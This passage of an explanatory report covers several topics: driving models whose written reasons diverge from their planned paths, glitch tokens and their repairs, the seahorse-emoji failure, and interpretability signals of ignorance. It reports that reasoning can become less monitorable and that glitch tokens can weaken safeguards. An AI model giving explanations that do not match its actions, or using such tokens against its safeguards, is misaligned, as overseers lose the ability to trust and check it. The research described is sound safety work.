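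The path carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable sentences, so only about half of the 150 outputs had both a sound reason and a matching path. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A program could compare the sentence with the path while the car is driving and warn of a mismatch, a kind of check that no program in Uber's car was assigned to do.

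Yu and colleagues built several such programs, in which a language model judges whether the two agree. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of mismatches caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With only the path's coordinates, the programs scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Adding the path's position relative to the lanes raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82, but false alarms were still common. People had also removed the unreliable sentences beforehand, and a car on the road would need another way to do this.

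This check might not have helped in Tempe either. If a model failed to detect a woman with a bicycle, it might write that it was keeping its speed because the lane was clear, and then plan a straight path at that speed. The check would miss the error because the written explanation matched the path.

Training can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and the path it plans. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examined Alpamayo models after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. According to Yu and colleagues, the paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The paper's remedy is to reward faithful reasoning as well as an accurate path, with a second model scoring the faithfulness. The reliability of those scores depends on how well the second model can tell faithful reasoning from text that merely sounds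 right. The concern extends beyond driving. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning that people were less able to oversee the model by reading it.

### Stopping to ask for help

A driverless car that detects an unusual scene can abstain by stopping and asking a person, but a stationary car can be an obstacle. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed thousands of such junctions that day, but that they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for a reply.

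Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive five, so each car gets a reply almost immediately. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 20 minutes even though every request is reasonable and every answer is correct. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people when one event puts every car in the city in the same unusual situation.

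Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it also means a person will check fewer of those crossings.

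## Glitch tokens and the seahorse emoji that does not exist

A language model can fail on a single string of letters in an otherwise ordinary request. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that OpenAI's GPT models could not repeat certain strings, which researchers now call glitch tokens. The best known was SolidGoldMagikarp, the name of a Reddit user, which ChatGPT treated as the word "distribute". Others led to refusals, irrelevant answers or insults.

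In September 2025, an independent researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It instead returned a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, an unrelated language. The meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned roughly what the Abkhaz word meant but not how to write it.

### Tokens with almost no training examples

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so a language model receives these numbers instead of letters. The model then looks up each number in a table of embeddings, which are the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens.

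Developers build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, then repeatedly adds the most common neighbouring pair as a new token until the vocabulary is full.

Suppose a forum user called "qx7z" appears 50,000 times in the tokenizer's text. The software might join "q" and "x", then add "7", then "z", so the vocabulary gains "qx", "qx7" and "qx7z". If the developers later leave the forum out of the model's training data, that data will contain almost no examples of the three tokens. Even if they keep the forum, "qx" and "qx7" will be rare, because the tokenizer nearly always merges them into "qx7z".

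*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found many such leftovers. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username TheNitromeFan. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published their tokenizer's training text, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its odd tokens to single documents, including a file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect. When a user types one of these strings, the model receives a token that rarely appeared in its training data, even though it is in the vocabulary like any other.

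### Searching the weights for suspects

Land and Bartolo's method starts from what training does to an embedding. In most models, a token's input embedding receives corrections only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A common token's corrections offset the shrinking, but the embedding of a token that never appears only gets shorter. If each step multiplies it by 0.99999, less than 1% of its original length is left after 500,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the length, or norm, of their input embeddings:

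$$\lVert e_i\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k e_{ik}^2}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $e_{ik}$ is the $k$th number in it. The tokens with the shortest embeddings are the most suspect.

The ranking needs a different measure when a model uses the same table for input and output. At the output, a model scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying its final internal state by that token's embedding, and training adjusts all of these embeddings at every step. A token that never appears is always a wrong answer, so training pushes all such tokens in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo find that direction by averaging tokens they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. They then measure each token's cosine distance from the average:

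$$u = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} e_i, \qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

$T$ is the set of unused tokens, and $u$ is their average. The distance $C_i$ is 0 when a token points in the same direction as $u$ and 1 when it is at right angles to it. If $u = (3, 4)$, a token at $(6, 8)$ is twice as long as $u$ but points in the same direction, so its distance is 0 and it is very suspect. A token at $(4, 3)$ has a distance of 0.04, and one at $(4, -3)$ has a distance of 1.

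Both measures rank tokens but give no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspect 2% with three prompts that make repetition very likely. One shows about 20 examples of a device that repeats its input exactly. Another asks what the string means, in a conversation where the assistant has just repeated an unknown string in its answer. The third repeats the string over and over. A model should give an ordinary token a high probability after these prompts. Land and Bartolo count a suspect token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on all three.

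### How well the ranking worked

OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was a good test because its developers could supply counts of how often each token appeared in training. The rankings closely matched these counts, even for common tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 tokens they could test and confirmed 191. When they tested only the 993 most suspect tokens, they confirmed 175 of these, or about 92%, with 2% of the prompting. Only about one in 3,000 of the remaining tokens failed.

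The prompts are an imperfect standard. They repeat the string so often that a token may pass and still cause errors in an ordinary request. A model that tends to translate foreign words into English can also fail on a well-trained token. The norm ranking depends on training choices too. An earlier version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo could not rely on short input embeddings for that model.

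| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed, of those tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 of 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 of 999 | 0.10% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 of 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |
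| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.62% |

(For OLMo, the paper's overview gives 178 instead of 175. Slightly different versions of the ranking gave between 175 and 179.)

Most models had between 0.1% and 1%. The models in the first two rows, GPT-NeoX and OLMo, use essentially the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers built it from the text they used to train the model. OLMo's developers reused it with other data and got almost 18 times as many confirmed tokens. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2, including SolidGoldMagikarp, which is not among GPT-2's. The models differ in other ways as well, but both comparisons support the view that a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data is a main cause.

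### What researchers have found since 2024

Later counts are much higher, mostly because the tests are looser. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gave models one attempt to repeat each token and counted the token as a glitch if the reply was wrong. It found 4,743 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in the base version. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) added two tasks, spelling each token and giving its number of characters. In ten open models, including recent ones from the Qwen and Gemma families, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary failed at least one of the three tasks, and between 6.8% and 9.6% failed at repetition.

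The tokens in these larger counts cannot all be essentially untrained, which is how Fan and colleagues describe glitch tokens. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 to spell "ispiele", it replied "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The string is the end of *Beispiele*, German for "examples", so the model had apparently learned the token's meaning but not its spelling. A model receives a token as a single number and has to learn the spelling indirectly, so it can fail a spelling test on a word it otherwise handles well.

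The GPT-5 case also complicates the 2024 method, because a search for short embeddings alone would have missed many suspicious tokens. OpenAI's models since GPT-4o, including the openly released GPT-oss, use the same tokenizer, so the researcher examined GPT-oss's embeddings and tried the suspicious tokens on GPT-5. Many of these tokens, including Abkhaz words and Chinese gambling phrases, had unusually long embeddings, and the reason is unclear.

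Evidence about the newest closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues state that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite only a user's bug report about endless repetition for GPT-6 and a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, for Claude. The post describes strange replies to the unfinished phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author thinks Claude was continuing an incomplete prompt. Every word in that phrase is common, so this looks like a different kind of failure.

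### Removing tokens and filtering input

Glitch tokens are easiest to fix before the main training run. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data, processing both in the same way, and searching for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, when the vocabulary can still change.

Removing a token from a finished model is harder, because longer tokens may depend on it. Tang and colleagues deleted the rules that produce glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, so that the tokenizer split those strings into smaller pieces. This fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens (36.8%) but broke about 10,300 normal ones (9.7%). In a Qwen model, for example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". After the deletion, it split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed the tests on it.

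An operator could instead filter glitch tokens out of users' requests. That prevents strange replies but also deletes part of what the user wrote. Someone writing in Abkhaz would lose the word for "population", and a programmer might lose the name of a function.

*GlitchPatch* keeps the text and changes only how it enters the model. The tokenizer works as usual, and then a lookup table replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. "Rastructure" on its own might enter as "ra" and "structure", while "Infrastructure" remains a single token. To choose a replacement, the software scores the most promising candidates on 12 test prompts:

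$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

$N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of prompts that failed before and now succeed, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number that succeeded before and now fail. $m_+$ is the number that succeeded originally, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token succeeded on four of twelve prompts. A replacement that fixes seven of the other eight, breaks none and adds two tokens scores 0.58. If it also breaks one of the original four, it scores 0.08. The software accepts a replacement only if it scores above 0.05 and passes further tests.

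Tang and colleagues report that this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and, by design, changed no normal ones. Some glitch tokens have no replacement. In one Qwen model, 5% of the glitch tokens were single bytes or other short strings that no combination of normal tokens could spell. Operators also have to rebuild the table whenever the model's weights change.

### Changing the model

Another approach is to give the token the training it missed. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned five whole models on requests to repeat glitch tokens, paired with correct answers, but the models' average score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlitchEdit, which needs no training and edits only the embeddings, mixing a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens.

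GlitchCleaner leaves the original weights alone and adds small trainable branches to some of the later layers. Each branch changes a table of weights $W$ to

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB.$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow tables whose product has the same size as $W$, $r$ is the number of columns in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights, while $A$ and $B$ with $r = 4$ contain 8,000 in total. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 when the input includes a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise, so requests without a listed token go through the original model.

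Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.9% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 69.4% in a Gemma model to 94.8% in a Mistral model. An earlier method, GlitchProber, which corrects unusual activations while the model runs, repaired 50.1%. The mathematics score stayed almost the same, at 31.0%, and one model's speed fell from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second.

The repair rate is less impressive than it looks, because Fan and colleagues tested the branches on the same tokens and request they had trained them on. A model could pass by learning those answers without getting better at using the token elsewhere. In their comparison, Tang and colleagues required success on repetition, spelling and length. They also tested five models on questions about names, copying and code completion, with a glitch token in each input.

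| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Correct answers on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added branches | 70.7% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | Choice of tokens | 85.1% | 67.8% |

Tang and colleagues developed two of these methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The last column matters most to users, and it shows that a token can pass the repair test and still cause errors in practice. Even with the best method, the models got about a third of the answers wrong.

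### An idea with no token to express it

Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has no seahorse. In 2025, users who asked chatbots for one got long, confused replies. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes GPT-5 offering dozens of wrong emojis before settling on a dragon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 said that the emoji existed, produced a unicorn and then began to correct itself. The models had a usable idea of a seahorse emoji but no vocabulary entry for it, whereas a glitch token is an entry that a model cannot use properly.

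Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher at the time, explained the failure in a 2025 post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* Her tool was the logit lens, which an author known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, according to mlx.void.app's *The logit lens*. A language model carries an internal state, a long list of numbers, through its layers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by the table of output embeddings to get a logit for every token. The logit lens performs the same multiplication on the state after an earlier layer:

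$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the output table. The tokens with the highest logits are roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose a state has only three numbers, which stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". The output embeddings are $(3, 0, 0)$ for the word "sea", $(0, 3, 0)$ for the word "horse", $(2, 0, 2)$ for a fish emoji and $(0, 2, 2)$ for a horse emoji. The lens then gives these invented logits:

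| State | "sea" | "horse" | Fish emoji | Horse emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle layer, (3, 2, 0) | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Last layer, (3, 2, 3) | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The last state is a sensible combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". An emoji with the embedding $(2, 2, 2)$ would score 16, well above the other tokens, but the table has no such row. The fish emoji scores highest among the available tokens, and softmax gives it a probability of 84%. As with the house numbers that were classified as animals and vehicles, we can't tell from that probability that the right option is missing.

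*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an account by Brian Huang, according to which real models behave in much the same way. The model builds a state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". This would work if the emoji existed, but because it doesn't, the output step produces a different one. That emoji then becomes part of the model's input for the next token. The model can recognise a wrong emoji, such as a unicorn, as a mistake, but when it tries again it builds much the same state and can repeat the error.

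*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) concludes that this is not ordinary hallucination, because the fault lies in the output. But the output is only half of the problem, since a model that correctly believed there was no seahorse emoji would not try to produce one. The logit lens explains why the model produces the wrong emoji, but not why it tried to produce a seahorse. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests two sources for the false belief. Many people believe the emoji exists, so the training data probably contains their mistake. The belief is also a reasonable guess, given how many other sea animals have emojis. Somebody did propose a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018.

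The lens also has technical limits. Training does not prepare the earlier states for this multiplication, so their readings can be meaningless, and researchers have developed refined versions to address this. The lens can also show only what is in the vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have used to study questions about unknown names, can pick out features that match no single token.

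Newer models do better on the factual question of whether the emoji exists, though not consistently. In one small poll of several models by the AI company Opper, GPT-5 said that it did, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 said that it did not. In another Opper poll, five of six models, including GPT-5.4, correctly said no, but Kimi K2.5 reversed its answer and gave the code for the bison emoji. In a third, Grok 4.20 invented a release date and gave the same bison code. These are single answers from models that their developers have since replaced, and Kimi's reversal shows that one answer is weak evidence. The polls also don't test whether a model that wrongly believes the emoji exists would still go into a loop.

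### What outsiders gain from open weights

Most of these discoveries depended on access to a model's weights. Ranking embeddings requires a single pass over one table, whereas testing every token with three prompts, as Tang and colleagues did, takes almost 800,000 requests for a model with 262,144 tokens. The logit lens requires access to the model's internal states. Outside inspection has also led to repairs. Google's Gemma team corrected a tokenizer fault after Land and Bartolo reported it, and anyone with the weights can install GlitchCleaner or edit embeddings without waiting for the developer. Researchers have also traced repetitive loops in a family of open models to a few units. They suppressed the loops by editing weights, in one case by reversing the sign of a single unit, although some longer loops remained.

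The same access helps people who want a model to fail. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that glitch tokens can weaken a model's safeguards and that the effect can carry over to models with other tokenizers. The researchers informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An open model can also reveal information about a closed one, as GPT-oss did about GPT-5.

Weights also reveal something about training data. The researcher who studied GPT-oss took about 50 of its Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked GPT-5 to translate each one four times. GPT-5 got more than a third of them right every time and a similar share wrong every time. A model is unlikely to translate a token it has never seen, so the correct answers are good evidence that those phrases were in GPT-5's training data. Some of these phrases came from adult websites. The ones GPT-5 recognised tended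 to appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, which may have been their source, or they may just be more common across the web.

Outsiders could use such a test to check what a developer has not disclosed, but the developer may see it as a leak of trade secrets. The test works only for strings that have their own token. Fine-tuning can leave broader traces. When researchers compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the difference revealed the subject even when the model was processing unrelated text.

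Keeping the weights secret would give only limited protection against glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found candidates for Claude 2 from its published tokenizer alone, by looking for long tokens inside even longer ones, and confirmed some of them by prompting Claude 2.1. An attacker can do the same, though more slowly than with the weights. A developer has the weights and can run the full search before release, which would leave outsiders much less to find. If the developer skips this search, a closed model is easier to repair than an open one, because one change on the company's servers reaches every user, while each copy of an open model keeps the fault until the person running it installs the repair.

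## Questions about unknown people: signals of ignorance inside language models

A language model can fail to recognize a name even when all of the name's tokens are common. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, when the player Wilson Brown was born. No such player exists, and the model's reply was that it did not have access to details such as birthdates. When the researchers strengthened one feature inside the model and asked again, the reply described Brown as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

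Researchers call a made-up answer like this a hallucination. The first stage of training makes such answers likely because it rewards a model for continuing text plausibly. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" nearly always continues with a sport. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this sentence to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku without the usual chat format, and the model continued it with "pickleball". Later training teaches a model to decline such questions when it acts as an assistant. In the chat format, Haiku replied with an apology that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

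A model that declines questions about Batkin but answers questions about Michael Jordan must have some internal signal that separates the two names. If engineers can read that signal, they could check it before an answer reaches the user.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The single numbers in a model's internal state are hard to interpret, because each one usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that separated defects from distractions in the PatchCore study, rewrites the state as a short list of active features. For a state $x$, it computes

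$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training sets the two tables of weights, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise replaces it with zero. The numbers in $a(x)$ are the strengths of the features. Each row $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $j$ contributes to the reconstructed state $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

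$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a(x)\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is a constant. The autoencoder therefore has to reproduce the state accurately with as few features as possible.

Suppose the state is $(3, 4)$ and there are three features, with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions, and all the constants are zero. The dot products of the state with these directions are 3, 4 and 5. With a threshold of 4.5, only the third feature stays active, with a strength of 5, and $5 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ reproduces the state exactly. The other two features could also reproduce it, with strengths of 3 and 4, but the penalty would be $2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. Real autoencoders have far more features than the state has numbers, and people label each feature by reading the passages that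 activate it most.

A label is only a guess until somebody tests it. Researchers often do this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the state while the model is running:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j.$$

In the example, adding half a unit of the third direction moves the state to $(3.3, 4.4)$ and raises the feature from 5 to 5.5. If the model's answers then change as expected from the feature's label, the feature influences those answers. Pasting a copyright tag onto a car showed in the same way that the tag influenced the horse classifier.

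### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked Gemma models to complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They then examined the model's state at the last token of each name. For every feature they calculated

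$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}},$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. To find features for known names, they reversed the subtraction.

The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name. A feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.2 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.6 on everything, so the ranking favours features that track recognition in general over those that track knowledge of one subject. The highest-ranked features were in the model's middle layers. The top feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the top feature for known names responded to the correct versions. The features for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended.

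Researchers tested steering on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model declined to answer almost all of the questions. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write the direction for unknown names into its internal state.

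That last experiment is the best evidence that the signal matters in ordinary use. To steer the model, the researchers had added a direction about twice as long as the state, and such a large change may show more about what a signal can do than about what it normally does. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version. Training a model to decline therefore seems to build on a recognition signal already present in the base model. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the question. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature for unknown names made them attend less to known names too.

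Asking the model directly was less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

The researchers also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers among questions the model does not decline, and found one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, with an AUC of 0.732. The feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", which supports its label, but a filter based on it would either miss many false answers or block many correct ones. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of self-knowledge could be specific to recalling facts, so other kinds may not exist in the same form.

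### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

A list of active features does not show how they affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps between one prompt and its answer. They first trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its original units. They kept the original attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

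Each arrow in the graph links two features, and its strength is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. The researchers deleted weak arrows and grouped related features by hand. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

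In the graph for Michael Batkin, features that are active in any chat switched on a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer", so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further. In the graph for Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, so the model could reply "Basketball".

The invented figures below show how these influences add up. The "can't answer" feature is active only if its total is above zero.

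| Influence on "can't answer" | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan | Andrej Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Unfamiliar name | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Known name or answer | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| Total | +8 | −5 | −1 |

When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal even though the model lacked the relevant fact. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. In the table, halving Karpathy's −6 would raise his total to +2. Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name did not activate the features.

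Other interventions were mostly consistent with this account. Activating the known-name features made Haiku give Batkin a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the known-answer features for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most effects required far stronger changes than the model produces by itself. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The published cases are successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

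Larger models may be especially prone to the Karpathy error, because they recognise more names. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen Wikidata entries, each including three specified facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong subject in 54.8% of their answers, compared with 11.9% for large commercial models. The share of wrong facts in the remaining answers differed by less, about 25 percentage points. Nearly 40% of the stronger models' answers had exactly one wrong or missing fact. A signal that detects only unfamiliar names would miss most of these errors.

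### Finding a direction from pairs of questions

Researchers can find a signal of ignorance without an autoencoder. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differ only in one name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They averaged the model's state over each group and took the difference:

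$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{fictional}} - \bar{x}_{\text{real}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

If the averages are $(4, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$, their difference is $(3, 4)$, which has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same direction as the active feature in the earlier example.

The researchers calculated the direction from 64 pairs and tested it on another 128, mostly with Qwen3-4B but also with Llama 3.2 3B. Adding the direction to the state in the middle layers made Qwen decline more questions about fictional names, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had no clear effect. The method worked less well when the two groups of questions came from unrelated collections, probably because the difference then included topic and style as well as ignorance.

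Adding the direction also made Qwen decline more questions that it should have answered, so the method shifts the balance between the two errors and may not make the model better at telling which questions it should answer. Itai and colleagues built the test questions by the same procedure as the questions used to produce the direction, and they say that its effect on other kinds of question is untested. Their judge, another language model, checked only whether Qwen had declined, not whether its answers were correct.

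### Why models answer when the signal is present

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models often answer questions even when their internal states contain signs that they should not. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required a document that the researchers had removed.

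They measured a model's inclination just before it writes its first token. Let $A$ be the set of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as the start of "Don't know", let $C$ be all other tokens, and let $z_t$ be the logit of token $t$. The margin is

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t.$$

If the best answering token has a logit of 12 and the best declining token has a logit of 9, the margin is 3, and softmax makes the answering token about 20 times as likely. The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. Depending on the model, 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin.

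The final state is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the margin is also a sum of their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every component and tuned the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. In separate runs, they then pushed all the dials towards "on" or towards "off". The components whose dials resisted the push form what they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

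The labels oversimplify what the components do. Removing the components that favour answering caused far more switches from declining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), although it should have made the model decline more often. Nguyen and colleagues think these components also help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, and that it can't do so without them.

The circuit was still useful for prediction. A small network took the contributions of 16 to 64 components and a few summary statistics as input, and determined whether the model should answer.

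| Basis for the decision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 69.2% |
| The same number of randomly chosen other components | 69.4% |
| HaMI, a detector that reads the full internal state | 79.2% |
| The circuit | 81.4% |

The main benefit was fewer unnecessary refusals. The share of answerable questions that the system wrongly declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The share of unanswerable questions that it answered fell less, from about 30% to 25% if the test had equal numbers of both kinds, which fits the paper's averages.

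The researchers also tested the system on two collections of questions it had not been trained on, and added two larger models. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and collection, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. On one collection, SelfAware, it rose from 67% to 76%. These figures combine both kinds of error, so we cannot tell from them how many false answers the system prevented on new kinds of question. The researchers also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so their work would not cover the request for a paper by Karpathy.

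### Whether simple probes work as well

A linear probe is the standard cheap alternative to these methods. It multiplies the state by one list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -3$, the state $(3, 4)$ gives 88%. Engineers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as questions the model answered correctly or incorrectly. An autoencoder instead learns its features without labels, and someone then has to find the relevant ones.

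In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on data unlike the training examples. They were testing for harmful intent in users' requests rather than ignorance, but a detector for unusual inputs also has to work on unfamiliar data. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being. Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the Gemma study of known and unknown names.

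*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on single datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. Both the autoencoders and the simpler methods could reveal shortcuts and poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers report that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against. They did not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

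The features themselves may also be unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's state fairly well with features that mean little.

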